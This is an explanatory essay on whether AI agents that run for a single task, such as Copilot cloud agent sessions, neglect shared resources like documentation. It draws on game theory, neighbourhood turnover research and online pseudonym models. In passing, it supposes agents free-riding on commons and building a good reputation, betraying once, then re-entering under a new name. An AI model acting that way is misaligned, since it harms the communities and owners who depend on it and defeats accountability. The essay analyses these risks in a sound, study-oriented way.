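# Do Short-Lived AI Agents Have Enough Stake in the Future to Look After Shared Resources?

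## Why a short-lived agent might neglect what it shares

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task on its own. It takes an action, such as editing a file or sending a message, checks the result, and then chooses the next action. Many agents are run for only one task, starting with no memory of earlier work and stopping when the task is done or time runs out. Yet they often work on things that many people depend on, such as free software and public websites. In human groups, people who expect to leave soon, or who can easily change their name, tend to contribute less to shared resources, and short-lived agents might do the same.

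Copilot cloud agent, a coding agent run by the software hosting site GitHub, is a typical case. A developer picks a problem from a project's list and assigns it to Copilot. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, the agent then works in its own temporary computing environment, where it can read the code, change it and run tests. It can open only one pull request (a proposed change for the project to review) per task. A session lasts at most 59 minutes, and nobody can extend the limit. Suppose that in the fiftieth minute the agent reads a badly outdated page of the project's documentation that is unrelated to its task. A correction would help everyone who reads the page later, but the session will end before any of them arrives.

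### What ends with the session

When a session ends, the instance ends with it. The instance is the one running copy of the model, together with its context, the text the model has in front of it. The model's weights, the numbers set in training that govern its behavior, don't change, and other sessions run on them. The account name also remains, since every change the agent saves lists Copilot as author and the human who gave the task as co-author. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) announced a permanent link from each change to the full log of the session behind it.

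Even an agent's memory can outlast its session. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent remembers context within the same pull request* (2025) says that a reviewer's comment starts a new session that keeps the context of the previous one. A separate feature, Copilot Memory, stores facts about a project for later sessions, and GitHub deletes any that go unused for 28 days.

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, makes a similar distinction. Its *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted agent in three parts: a log of everything that has happened, a loop that calls the model, and a sandbox in which code runs. The loop and the sandbox are disposable. If the loop crashes, the system starts another, which reads the log and resumes from the last event. By default, according to Anthropic as quoted by VentureBeat, "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". Developers can change this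 default. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memories stored as files that developers can export and manage. How much of an agent survives its task is therefore mostly a design decision.

A stake is what an actor stands to gain or lose from the later state of a shared resource. It can belong to the instance, which in the Copilot example lasts at most 59 minutes. It can attach to the agent's name, if a good record under that name brings more work or better treatment. It can belong to the model, whose next thousand sessions may run into the same stale page. It can also belong to the owner, the person or organisation that deployed the agent, who could be held responsible for it and may go on using the project for years.

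### The price of contributing

The documentation is a public good, a shared benefit that exists only if somebody contributes. The time volunteers have for reviewing pull requests is a common-pool resource, which each use depletes, as each catch depletes a fishery. An agent can let a project down by leaving the documentation to decay or by overloading the reviewers. Both resources are commons, and free-riding means taking the benefit without contributing.

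Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a small game in *CoopEval*, their benchmark of cooperation among language models. They say the game may represent a digital commons such as Wikipedia or an open-source project. Each of three players has 1 unit and either keeps it or puts it into a common pot. The organiser multiplies the pot by 1.5 and divides it equally among all three, including any who put nothing in.

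| Players who contribute | Payoff to each contributor | Payoff to each free-rider |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | – |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 | – | 1 |

Each unit a player puts in the pot becomes 1.5 units, which are split equally among the three players. The contributor therefore loses 0.5 overall, whatever the others do, while each of the other two gains 0.5. A player that considers only its own payoff will keep its unit. If all three do so, they end with 1 each instead of the 1.5 each would have had if all had contributed.

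Repetition can change this. Suppose that after every round, another follows with probability δ, called the continuation probability. Under a rule called grim trigger, players contribute until someone fails to, and then never contribute again. Tewolde and colleagues use this rule to prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium if δ is high enough. In an equilibrium, no player gains by changing its own behaviour alone.

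How high depends on three payoffs. Let R be what a player gets when all cooperate (1.5), T what a lone free-rider gets (2), and P what each gets when nobody contributes (1). A player that keeps contributing can expect

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1−δ).

A player that free-rides now takes T once and P from then on:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1−δ).

Contributing is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P) = (2−1.5)/(2−1) = 0.5.

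The free-rider gains 0.5 once and then loses 0.5 in every later round, so the threat works if the player can expect at least one later round. At δ = 0.8 it can expect four, so it would gain 0.5 by free-riding but lose 2 over the later rounds. If it expects fewer than one, a harsher threat would not help, because a player can always secure 1 by keeping its unit. Even when the threat works, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed. Tewolde and colleagues note that everybody free-riding is still an equilibrium.

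Now let the players come and go. After each round a fresh agent takes over a given place with probability m, and an agent counts only the payoffs from rounds in which it still takes part. For it to lose anything in the next round, the game has to continue and the agent has to be there, which happens with probability δ(1−m). The condition becomes

δ(1−m) ≥ 0.5.

At δ = 0.8, cooperation fails once m exceeds 0.375. An agent that lasts for a single round has m = 1, so the condition for cooperation fails at every δ. On these assumptions, the agent's incentives are the same even if the project continues for decades.

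The assumptions are strong. Everyone sees who contributed. Agents are replaced at random, so a free-rider is no more likely to be replaced than anyone else. Newcomers know the record and continue the punishment their predecessors began. A departing agent places no value on what its successor earns.

### When strangers can see the record

Grim trigger is a form of direct reciprocity, in which a player cooperates because the same partners can repay or punish it later. This poorly suits agents that meet once and then stop running. Under indirect reciprocity, a player cooperates because third parties will see its record and treat it accordingly.

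The standard model comes from *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998). Two players meet at random, one as potential donor and one as recipient. Helping lowers the donor's payoff by c and raises the recipient's by a larger amount, b. It also raises the donor's public score by one point, while refusing lowers it by one, and donors can decide whether to help based on the recipient's score. The same two players almost never meet again, so a donor can't expect the recipient to return the help. In one simulation with 100 players, b = 1 and c = 0.1, each player took part in an average of 2.5 meetings per generation. More successful strategies left more offspring, and after 166 generations every player used the strategy of helping anyone whose score was zero or higher.

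In a simplified version with only good and bad scores, Nowak and Sigmund derived a condition for this kind of cooperation to hold out against players who never help:

q > c/b,

where q is the probability of knowing the other player's score. If help costs a tenth of what it brings, players must know the record in more than one meeting out of ten. A further condition concerns length of life. The average number of rounds per generation has to exceed (bq+c)/(bq−c). With b = 1, c = 0.1 and full information, that comes to about 1.2 rounds. With q = 0.2 it is 3 rounds, and with q = 0.11 it is 21.

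For short-lived agents, this result is much more hopeful than the turnover calculation. A very short life is enough to sustain cooperation if an agent's record is visible, though agents must live longer if their records are less visible. But the model only loosely resembles a commons. A donor can refuse to help one player with a bad score, while a project that publishes its documentation cannot easily keep one free-rider from reading it. The project would have to penalise the free-rider in another way, for instance when it next submits a pull request. Cooperation was also less common in larger groups. When Nowak and Sigmund let about ten bystanders see each meeting, cooperative strategies made up 90 per cent of the population in groups of 20 but 18 per cent in groups of 100, because a smaller share of the group saw any given act.

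Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Virtual Agent Economies* that in markets where AI agents trade with one another, a robust reputation system would make the long-term benefits of good standing outweigh the immediate gains from selfish or deceitful conduct. This requires that an agent's reputation last and be tied to something identifiable.

### Four claims inside one worry

"Short-lived" can describe an agent that lacks a future in a group, a memory, a reputation or relationships. An agent might lack any one of these and keep the rest. Someone about to retire, for example, has little future in the firm but still has a memory, a reputation and friends there.

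The simplest argument is that a short-lived agent has no future to protect. This is the turnover calculation, in which the threat of punishment does not deter an agent that will be gone before the punishment comes. The argument depends on how much time the agent has left, so it would hold even if the agent had perfect memory.

A different claim is that nobody remembers the sanctions. An agent without memory cannot learn from having been punished, and it cannot recognise a partner that free-rode on an earlier occasion. Here the assumption that newcomers know the record does a lot of work. Suppose instead that they arrive ignorant and contribute in their first round, as grim trigger prescribes for a new game. A free-rider then collects 0.5 from each newcomer before the newcomer has seen anything. With two other places, each refilled with probability m, that is worth m per round on average,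 so the punishment costs the free-rider only 0.5 − m a round where it used to cost 0.5. Working this through gives

δ(1−m)² ≥ 0.5,

and at δ = 0.8 the highest turnover that cooperation can survive drops from 0.375 to about 0.21. A shared log that every newcomer reads would restore the original figure, even though no single agent would live any longer.

A record deters misconduct only if the offender has to keep it. A party that can drop a bad name and return under a new one, a move known as whitewashing, has little to fear. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) applies this to markets for AI agents. If an agent isn't tied to a verified, lasting person or firm, the agent or whoever controls it can build up a good reputation, exploit it in one profitable betrayal, and re-enter under a new identity. The agent need not be short-lived for this to work, and the controller, who profits from it, is not short-lived.

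The last claim is that a short-lived agent has no ties to others. This mainly affects what the agent does when somebody else damages the commons, and has less effect on its own contributions. Sociologists use the term collective efficacy for trust among neighbours combined with a willingness to step in for the common good. People who have just moved in may not have had time to build it. A related idea in game theory is the second-order free-rider, a player that contributes its own share but leaves the burden of punishing offenders to others. An agent with a long future and a public record could still be a second-order free-rider if it has no ties to the others who share the commons.

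### Whose payoff counts

All four claims assume that the agent pursues its own payoff. This assumption comes from game theory, and experimenters build it in, as when Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points. Outside a game, it is unclear what an instance's own payoff would be. If a Copilot session leaves the stale documentation page unfixed, the minutes saved benefit whoever assigned the task, not the session.

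If the agent acts for its owner, the turnover that matters is the owner's. If δ is again 0.8 and the owner has a 5 per cent chance of leaving the project after each round, the effective continuation probability is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. That is well above 0.5, even if the owner sends a new instance every time. But if the owner wants one bug fixed and will never return, a long-lived agent has no more reason than a short-lived one to mend the documentation. The owner's continued involvement also helps only if others can find the owner, which is far from guaranteed. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes agents as temporary programs that anyone can copy, with no legal entity to hold liable, and calls the result an "accountability vacuum".

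An agent may also act from dispositions its model learned in training, without calculating anything about the future. A model trained to leave shared things in good order might correct a shared page in the last minute of its only session, while one trained only to complete its assigned task might ignore the page for years. People don't act only out of a stake in the future either. *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 2005), a review of theory and experiments, reports that some players give money to strangers even when they know nobody will hear of it, though many give much more when their record is passed on.

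If three copies of the same model play the public goods game and are bound to choose alike, each gets 1.5 if they all contribute and 1 if none do, so contributing is better even with no threat of punishment and no future rounds. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports early experiments in which language models generally cooperated more when told that the other player was similar to them. However, it made little difference whether the similarity score came from a meaningful test or was arbitrary, so the effect is an unreliable basis for protecting a commons.

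Tewolde also gives the best reason to keep assuming that agents are self-interested, at least as a stress test. Agents in an open system come from many makers and serve many users, so they may not all have been instructed to be considerate. Those that earn more for their users may attract more users, and people may copy them. A model that mends documentation at its owner's expense could therefore lose users to one that doesn't, however briefly each instance runs.

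## Residential turnover and collective efficacy in Chicago

The turnover calculation showed that a self-interested player who will soon be gone has little reason to contribute. City neighbourhoods are a place to test that reasoning, because residents come and go much faster in some than in others, and neighbours share public goods such as safe streets.

Sampson, Raudenbush and Earls (1997), in *Neighborhoods and violent crime*, used interviews with 8,782 residents of 343 Chicago neighbourhoods in 1995. They proposed that some neighbourhoods are more violent than others partly because their residents have less collective efficacy (mutual trust and readiness to step in). They expected high turnover to weaken collective efficacy, since social ties take time to form, and homeownership to strengthen it, since homeowners have money invested in the area.

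### Measuring what neighbours expect of one another

The neighbourhoods had about 8,000 people each. Interviewers asked residents how likely it was that their neighbours would step in if

- children were skipping school and hanging out on a street corner,
- children were spray-painting graffiti on a local building,
- children were showing disrespect to an adult,
- a fight broke out in front of their house, or
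- budget cuts threatened the nearest fire station.

Residents also said how far they agreed with five statements about trust, such as "people in this neighborhood can be trusted" and "this is a close-knit neighborhood". Scores on the two sets of questions had a correlation of 0.80 across neighbourhoods, so the researchers combined them into a single score.

The score measures what people expect their neighbours to do, which may differ from what the neighbours have done. Sampson (2006), in *Collective Efficacy Theory*, defends this choice on the grounds that where residents are very willing to step in, there may be little trouble and so few interventions to observe. Residents of the same neighbourhood often disagreed, and only 21 per cent of the variation in answers was between neighbourhoods. But averaging the answers of 20 to 50 people in each neighbourhood gave fairly reliable scores.

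The researchers measured residential stability by the share of people living in the same house as five years earlier and the share of homes that were owner-occupied, both from the 1990 census. A second index, concentrated disadvantage, combined poverty, unemployment, receipt of public assistance and related measures. A third, immigrant concentration, combined the shares of Latino and foreign-born residents.

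All three indices predicted collective efficacy, and together they accounted for about 70 per cent of the differences between neighbourhoods. With the other two held constant, a neighbourhood one standard deviation higher in stability scored 0.25 standard deviations higher in collective efficacy. The corresponding figures were −0.58 for disadvantage and −0.13 for immigrant concentration, so the association with disadvantage was more than twice as strong as the association with turnover.

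### How much of the link with violence it explains

Sampson, Raudenbush and Earls measured violence in three ways. They asked residents how often fights, robberies and similar events had happened nearby in the past six months, and whether anyone in their household had been a victim of violence in the neighbourhood. They took the 1995 homicide count from police records. They estimated the effect of stability on each measure twice, before and after taking collective efficacy into account. If turnover leads to violence by weakening collective efficacy, the effect of stability should shrink in the second estimate.

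| Measure of violence | Effect of stability | Effect after allowing for collective efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| Violence residents perceived | −0.102 | −0.056 |
| Violence against the household | −0.143 | −0.031 |
| Homicides | +0.093 | +0.208 |

The rows use different scales, so only the change within each row is meaningful. Collective efficacy accounts for about 45 per cent of the link between stability and perceived violence, and about 78 per cent of the link between stability and violence against the household. The rest of the second link is too small to distinguish from zero.

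Homicide does not fit the pattern. Stable neighbourhoods had slightly more homicides than otherwise similar unstable ones, and the gap widened when the researchers held collective efficacy constant. They commented that stability is no advantage to a neighbourhood if the expected collective efficacy does not come with it. Collective efficacy predicted less violence on all three measures. A neighbourhood two standard deviations higher in collective efficacy had about 30 per cent lower odds of violence against a household and about 40 per cent fewer expected homicides.

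### What the re-analysis reproduced

Maxwell, Garner and Skogan (2011), in *Collective Efficacy and Criminal Behavior in Chicago, 1995-2004*, repeated the analysis for the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice. The archived data lacked several things they needed, including the collective efficacy score, so they rebuilt the score from its components and went back to the census for the neighbourhood figures. They ran the analysis in two versions, and both reproduced the direction and statistical significance of all the main results. The one notable discrepancy was that they could not reproduce the reported link between a neighbourhood's earlier homicide rate and its 1995 rate.

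They then added police records for ten types of crime from 1995 to 2004. Neighbourhoods with more collective efficacy in 1995 had fewer homicides and rapes in that year and over the late 1990s. But collective efficacy did not consistently predict recorded robbery or assault, and it was unrelated to most property crime. Crime also did not fall faster where collective efficacy had been high. Maxwell and colleagues caution that errors in police records may explain some of these gaps.

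The re-analysis used the same interviews, so it confirms the calculations but does not show that the pattern holds elsewhere. Sampson describes some evidence that it does, from a comparison with Stockholm. Although the two cities are very different, housing stability was also associated with higher collective efficacy in Stockholm, and low collective efficacy with more violence.

### Violence also drives people out

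Turnover and violence could be linked because people leave dangerous places. Boggess and Hipp (2010), in *Violent Crime, Residential Instability and Mobility*, tested at once whether violence affects turnover and whether turnover affects violence, using yearly figures for 585 small areas of Los Angeles from 1992 to 1997. They first measured turnover by home sales. Sales rose faster in areas that began with more violence. A violent crime rate 1 per cent higher at the start added about 1.5 per cent to the average area's rate of sales over the period. They found no general effect of home sales on later violence, although more sales were associated with rising violence in areas with many Latino residents.

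When Boggess and Hipp used a measure that included renters, based on length of residence and the share of new households, they found that violence increased turnover and turnover increased violence, but the effect of violence was about twice as large. In areas with many African American residents, greater stability on this measure went with a worse trend in violence. They suggest that poorer renters there may have been unable to afford to leave. The same explanation might apply to the homicide result in Chicago, since a low moving rate does not show that residents want to stay.

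The Chicago study only partly guards against this problem. The census data were collected five years before the interviews, but they recorded moves made between 1985 and 1990, some of which may have been responses to violence. When the researchers estimated the effect of collective efficacy on violence, they repeated the analysis controlling for the homicide rate from 1988 to 1990, and the effect remained. They did not apply this control when estimating the effect of stability on collective efficacy, so the figure of 0.25 may partly reflect earlier violence that both drove people away and left those who stayed less trusting.

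### Two reasons turnover might matter

If turnover does weaken a neighbourhood, one explanation is that people who expect to leave have less stake in it, because they have less to lose if it declines. The other is that new arrivals do not yet share their neighbours' expectations, so they do not know what is expected of them or whether anyone would support them if they stepped in. Either problem can occur without the other, since a family that bought a house last week has a large stake but may know nobody, while a tenant of twenty years whose lease is ending may know everyone on the street but have little left to lose there.

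The Chicago measure of stability combines homeownership with length of residence, so it cannot separate these explanations. Individual residents' answers are only weak evidence. Homeowners rated their neighbours' collective efficacy higher, and people who had moved often in the past five years rated it lower, but years lived in the neighbourhood made no detectable difference.

Sampson emphasises shared expectations, which he argues do not require close friendships. Someone can count on a neighbour to break up a fight without having had dinner with them. He cites research on very poor neighbourhoods where residents had strong personal ties but could not use them to control what happened on the street. In one middle-class Black neighbourhood in Chicago, close ties also hampered efforts to get rid of gangs and drug dealing. In the 1997 data, collective efficacy remained by far the strongest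 predictor of violent crime after the researchers accounted for friendship and family ties, membership of local organisations and neighbourhood services.

Expected future contact still matters in Sampson's account. He writes that rational people have little reason to sanction others where there is "no expectation for future contact" or where residents mistrust one another. His theory therefore includes both explanations, and testing them separately requires other evidence.

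### Evidence from homeowners

If stake is what matters, homeowners should do more for their neighbourhood than renters who have lived there just as long. DiPasquale and Glaeser (1998), in *Incentives and Social Capital*, found that American homeowners were more likely to volunteer, join organisations and take part in local government. They suggested that homeowners may do more because they gain when the area improves and because they find it harder to move. Their results, which they call inconclusive, suggest that much of the difference may come from moving less often. It is still unclear whether people who stay longer do more because they have a future in the place or a history there.

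McCabe (2013), in *Are Homeowners Better Citizens?*, separated homeownership from time spent in the same home, using a US survey in which about 39,000 people answered questions about group membership. Among people who had lived in their homes for similar periods, homeowners had about 29 per cent higher odds than renters of belonging to a school, neighbourhood or community group. Length of residence made no detectable difference to membership. Homeowners were no more likely than renters to join sports or religious groups, so a general tendency to join groups does not seem to explain the result. In a separate sample, both homeownership and length of residence were associated with voting in local elections. Homeowners had 1.62 times the odds of voting that renters had, and people who had spent at least five years in the same home had more than twice the odds of those who had moved in within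 the past year.

This is good evidence for the importance of stake, at least in joining neighbourhood groups. But people choose whether to buy a home, and those who do may already be more inclined to look after a neighbourhood. Engelhardt, Eriksen and colleagues (2010), in *What Are the Social Benefits of Homeownership?*, avoided this problem with an experiment in Tulsa, Oklahoma. The organisers offered randomly chosen low-income households a savings account that added two dollars for every dollar saved towards a home. Four years later, among people who had begun as renters in unsubsidised housing, the homeownership rate was 7 to 11 percentage points higher in the group that had received the offer. Because the offers were random, the researchers could estimate the effect of owning a home without confusing it with the character of people who buy one.

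In an ordinary comparison of the 437 renters in the analysis, those who became homeowners were more politically active, which is the familiar pattern. The estimate based on the random offer showed no such benefit. Homeowners also did more repairs, but the increase was statistically clear only for repairs inside the house, which mainly benefit the household, and not for repairs outside, which neighbours also enjoy.

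The Tulsa experiment weakens the case that having a stake in a neighbourhood makes people look after it, but doesn't settle the question. The sample was small, the study covered only four years, and the results for neighbourhood involvement were too imprecise to contradict McCabe's. Still, the experiment shows how easily researchers comparing homeowners with renters can mistake differences in the kind of people who buy homes for an effect of owning one.

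### Evidence from newcomers

Timing is another way to tell the explanations apart. If stake matters, people should do less for their neighborhood as their departure approaches. If shared expectations matter, they should do less just after arriving, even if they plan to stay.

*Human cooperation in changing groups in a large-scale public goods game* (Otten, Frey and colleagues, 2022) analysed about 1.5 million decisions by 135,000 players of Ikariam, an online strategy game. Up to 17 players share an island with a sawmill. The more wood they jointly contribute to it, the faster each player can collect wood, including those who contributed nothing. Members cannot keep newcomers out or expel free-riders. Players can have towns on several islands, so the same person may be a newcomer on one island and an established member on another.

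On average, players contributed 14 per cent of their available resources as newcomers and 32 per cent as established members. Contributions rose to about 40 per cent after 20 weeks and then levelled off, and players came to behave like the rest of their group. Departures and arrivals often happened together, but when Otten and colleagues included both in the analysis, lower contributions were associated mainly with arrivals.

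A player who has just built a town usually plans to use it for some time, so a short future probably doesn't explain a low contribution. These results therefore favour shared expectations as the explanation, but they don't rule out others. A new town may have more urgent uses for its resources. Some players may also have left without planning to, and so had no reason to contribute less beforehand.

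A laboratory experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of expectations. In *You Can't Put Old Wine in New Bottles*, McCarter and Sheremeta (2013) had groups of four play a coordination game, in which players do well by matching one another's choices. Halfway through, they replaced two members of each group. Trust fell and the groups did worse. Telling the remaining members about the newcomers' past performance reduced the damage, but only if the newcomers also knew how the remaining members had performed.

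Oishi, Rothman and colleagues (2007), in *The Socioecological Model of Procommunity Action*, suggest that identification with a group is a related mechanism. They found that residents of stable communities more often bought a special licence plate that helped pay for conservation in their state. In cities with stable populations, attendance at home baseball games also depended less on whether the team was winning. Both comparisons could reflect other differences between places, so the researchers also ran an experiment comparing stable with changing groups. Stability led participants to do more for their group, partly by strengthening their sense of belonging to it. That sense of belonging can develop without any financial stake, and it involves more than knowing what others expect.

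Studies of hunter-gatherers support both sides. Smith, Dyble and colleagues (2016) found, in *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation*, that among the Agta of the Philippines, camps whose membership changed less had more reciprocal sharing. They attribute this to the greater chance of meeting again, though people in stable camps also have more history together. The Hadza of Tanzania move between camps often. Yet *Hunter-Gatherers Maintain Assortativity in Cooperation despite High Levels of Residential Change*, which used four years of data, found that people in the same camp behaved alike in a public goods game, while camps differed from one another. Individuals were not very consistent from year to year, which suggests that how much they cooperated depended more on the camp they were in than on any fixed trait.

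### What carries over to software agents

An agent that runs for a single task is both a newcomer and about to leave. If it behaved like a person, both explanations would predict neglect, but they suggest different remedies. If the problem is a lack of stake, someone with a lasting stake has to direct the agent's work. For example, a landlord can keep a building in good order by directing a caretaker who will leave next month.

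If the problem is a lack of shared expectations, agents have an advantage over people. Ikariam players took about twenty weeks to reach their full level of contribution. A software project can put the same rules into the context of every instance before that instance does anything. Agents may also develop rules among themselves, as some did within days in July 2026.

But giving an agent a rule does not by itself create collective efficacy. Interviewers in Chicago asked about a belief people held about others, whether neighbours could be counted on to act. An agent instructed to report damaged pages knows what it should do, but not whether other agents will do the same or whether anyone will read the report. McCarter and Sheremeta's result suggests that this knowledge has to be mutual. Agents from different owners, each with private instructions, would not have it. They would come closer with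 public rules that every agent has to read and knows the others have read.

Agents also need permission to act. A Chicago resident can call out to a child spray-painting a wall, or campaign to save a fire station, without asking anyone first. A Copilot session can open only one pull request per task, so even when a project's expectations are clear, it might have no approved way to repair an unrelated page.

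People fleeing violence may explain part of the Chicago pattern, but this explanation applies only partly to AI agents. A Copilot session ends within 59 minutes whether the project is doing well or badly, so that part of the pattern is no reason to expect short-lived instances to neglect shared resources. Their owners, however, can abandon a failing project and take their agents elsewhere.

Sampson reports that collective efficacy in a Chicago neighbourhood predicted how much violence happened there, but not how much violence its young residents said they had committed, whether there or elsewhere. If agents are similar, the same model could look after one project and neglect another, depending on what each project leads it to expect.

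## Disposable names online and the price newcomers pay

Online, someone can leave a group in disgrace and rejoin it the same day under a new name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a case that the New York Times reported in 1998. A woman had won sympathy in an online group for people with eating disorders by inventing her troubles. When the members found out, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse, which also expelled her, and then to another. In a group for parents of premature babies, a similar deception went on for months. Afterwards, many parents stopped posting. Members agreed to give a coordinator information to verify that they were parents of premature babies, and the suspicion put some newcomers off.

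Friedman and Resnick asked how much cooperation can survive when anyone can freely abandon a name with a bad reputation, and how much of the burden falls on newcomers who have done nothing wrong.

### A game with free names

In their model, a large number of players meet in random pairs in every round. Each pair plays a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player either cooperates or defects, with these payoffs:

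| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 1 | −1 |
| You defect | 2 | 0 |

A player always earns one point more by defecting, whatever the other player does, but two cooperators earn 1 point each and two defectors earn 0. After each round, a fixed share of the players, α, leaves and the same number of new players arrives. Players don't know when they will leave. Everyone can look up what each name has done, but not who is behind it. At the start of any round, a player can take a new name without penalty, and the others can't tell that player from a real newcomer.

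If names were permanent, a simple rule would be enough for full cooperation: cooperate with everyone except a player who broke the rule in the previous round. A player who cheats gains 1 immediately. In the next round, its partner defects while it must cooperate to regain good standing, so it gets −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2. It takes this loss only if it remains in the game, which has probability 1−α. The rule therefore works if 2(1−α) ≥ 1, that is, if at most half the players leave each round. The turnover calculation for the public goods game gives the same limit when that game never ends.

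This rule fails when players can change names freely. A cheat can take its 2 points, pick a new name and meet a partner who trusts newcomers, then do the same in every later round.

Grim trigger would close this loophole if everyone followed it. After any defection, nobody would cooperate with anyone again, so a new name wouldn't help the cheat. In theory this threat sustains full cooperation, and nobody needs to distrust newcomers. But a single mistake ends all cooperation, and if 10,000 players each press the wrong key once in a thousand rounds, about ten mistakes happen per round. A malicious player could also end all cooperation with one defection, and Friedman and Resnick expect that somebody on the internet would do it for fun. Ending the punishment after a few rounds doesn't solve the problem in a large population, because a new mistake happens almost every round.

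### Paying dues

The convention that does work is "paying your dues". Veterans are players whose names have a record of following the convention. They cooperate with each other, and newcomers also cooperate with each other. When a veteran meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates but the veteran may defect, in which case the newcomer gets −1 and the veteran gets 2. A public random signal determines whether veterans defect against newcomers in a given round, so that newcomers lose out no more often than necessary. Everyone defects against a name that has broken the convention, so its holder does best to take a new name and go through the same treatment as a newcomer again.

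Suppose there are 1,000 players and α is 0.1. Each round has 100 newcomers and 900 veterans, who form 500 pairs, about 90 of them mixed. In a large population where mistakes are rare, the smallest share of rounds in which veterans must collect dues to deter cheating is

q = 1/((1−α)(2−α)),

or about 0.585 here. A newcomer then expects about −0.05 points in its first round, while a veteran expects about 1.06 per round. A veteran that cheats gains 1 point now. It has a 90 per cent chance of still being there in the next round, when it will expect 1.11 points less than if it had kept its good name. Its expected loss is 0.9 × 1.11 = 1, which exactly cancels the gain.

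Whenever a veteran collects dues, the pair earns 1 point in total instead of 2. This costs the population about 53 points per round out of a possible 1,000. In general, the loss per player per round is α/(2−α), and it grows with turnover:

| Players replaced each round | Average stay (rounds) | Encounters in which a newcomer pays | Share of possible payoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
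| 10% | 10 | 10.5% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 5 | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| 30% | 3.3 | 35.3% | 17.6% |

The average player loses 1/(2−α) points over a whole stay, which is always between half a point and one point. The loss from establishing a name therefore changes little with turnover, but players with shorter stays have fewer rounds to spread it over.

### Why no convention does much better

Friedman and Resnick proved that this loss is close to the smallest possible. Suppose the turnover rate α is below 0.3 and players make mistakes with a small probability ε. For any average payoff above 1 − α/(2−α), no equilibrium reaches that payoff if ε is small enough and the population is larger than some constant divided by ε. With permanent names the corresponding limit is 1, which is full cooperation. At the turnover rates the theorem covers, groups with free names can therefore still reach at least 82 per cent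 of the possible payoff, but they must treat newcomers badly to do so.

The proof has two main steps. First, veterans must on average expect to do sufficiently better than newcomers, or some player would cheat and return under a new name. Second, a large group can't avoid this by putting newcomers at a disadvantage only after a round in which somebody cheated, because some players regularly defect by mistake. One more defection hardly changes the total, so a player considering cheating can expect almost the same treatment on its return whether it cheats or not.

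Second, the least wasteful way to create the gap is for veterans to defect against newcomers, because the veteran gains 1 of the 2 points the newcomer loses. Letting newcomers play for low stakes until they have proved themselves wastes more, though it might seem kinder, because nobody receives what the newcomers give up.

The model assumes that the public record is complete and accurate. Friedman and Resnick acknowledge that real records depend on what people choose to report. eBay's founder had to urge users to leave negative comments, apparently because they feared getting one in return. The model also assumes that every chance to cheat is worth the same. Dues that deter ordinary cheating would not deter a player who can use its good reputation to cheat on one very large deal, a danger that *Tempting the Agent* examines.

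### What a good record is worth on eBay

Online traders give newcomers worse terms than people with established reputations. Friedman and Resnick give the example of an eBay seller who waits for a new buyer's cheque to clear before posting the goods, but sends them to an established buyer immediately. In online trades of cards for the game Magic, the trader without a reputation had to send a card first and hope the other would send one in return.

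If the theory is right, a new seller should also get lower prices than one with a good record. Early evidence from eBay supported this only in part. Two studies from 2000 (Lucking-Reiley and colleagues; Bajari and Hortaçsu) suggested that negative comments lowered selling prices for at least some kinds of goods, but neither showed a clear effect of positive comments. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) cites research in which sellers with strong histories got higher prices.

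The effect of positive comments matters more here than that of negative ones. eBay carries a user's comments over when the user changes names, but anyone can open a new account with a new email address. A seller with a damaged record will open one unless buyers pay new sellers even less than they pay him. Sellers acted as though their records were valuable. After one sale went wrong by accident, the seller sent the buyer a cheque for more than the purchase price and asked him not to leave a negative comment.

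Ratings can also become less informative over time. Hu and colleagues point to Airbnb, where nearly all listings have between 4.5 and 5 stars and much of the rise in ratings comes from laxer standards rather than better service.

### When most players are new

Dues stop working before newcomers are a majority, so a population made up mostly of newcomers cannot rely on them. As turnover rises, veterans have to collect dues more often to deter cheating. At about 38 per cent turnover, they must defect against every newcomer they meet, which happens in about 47 per cent of all encounters. Above that level, even constant dues are not enough to deter cheating. Above 50 per cent, as in the public goods game, full cooperation is impossible even with permanent names.

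An agent that runs for one task under a fresh name is an even harder case if it knows when it will stop. Friedman and Resnick assume that players don't know when they will leave, and they note that players who choose when to leave may defect just before going. They mention one possible answer from Tadelis (2000), whose model lets players sell their names when they leave, so that a good record is worth protecting until the end. An honest player that knows it will stay for only one round gets a slightly negative payoff under the dues convention, so it would do better to stay away.

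But the player in this model is whoever collects the payoffs and chooses the name, which for an AI agent is usually the owner rather than the instance. An owner that runs a thousand instances under one lasting name is distrusted as a newcomer only once, while an owner that gives every instance a new name is distrusted each time, because nobody can tell its agents from returning cheats. Distrust of newcomers would therefore give owners a reason to keep one name, even though each instance lasts less than an hour.

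Hu and colleagues doubt that this is enough. An owner can change the model, instructions or memory behind a name, so a good record may be a poor guide to how the agent will behave next time. They also argue that a bad record does not deter an agent that does not experience losing its reputation as a harm. The first point is a serious problem for anyone who uses the record to predict behavior. In Friedman and Resnick's model, however, a record matters because its holder has something to lose. That incentive can remain after an owner changes the AI model, provided that the same owner bears the loss if the new one behaves badly.

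### Charging for names

Friedman and Resnick's first remedy is an entry fee for each name. Veterans can then trust newcomers, because a cheat who returns under a new name has to pay again. If the site divides the fees among its participants, no value is lost. Refunding the fees creates other problems, because it gives people a reason to stay after they have lost interest, and people who expect a short stay will not get their money back.

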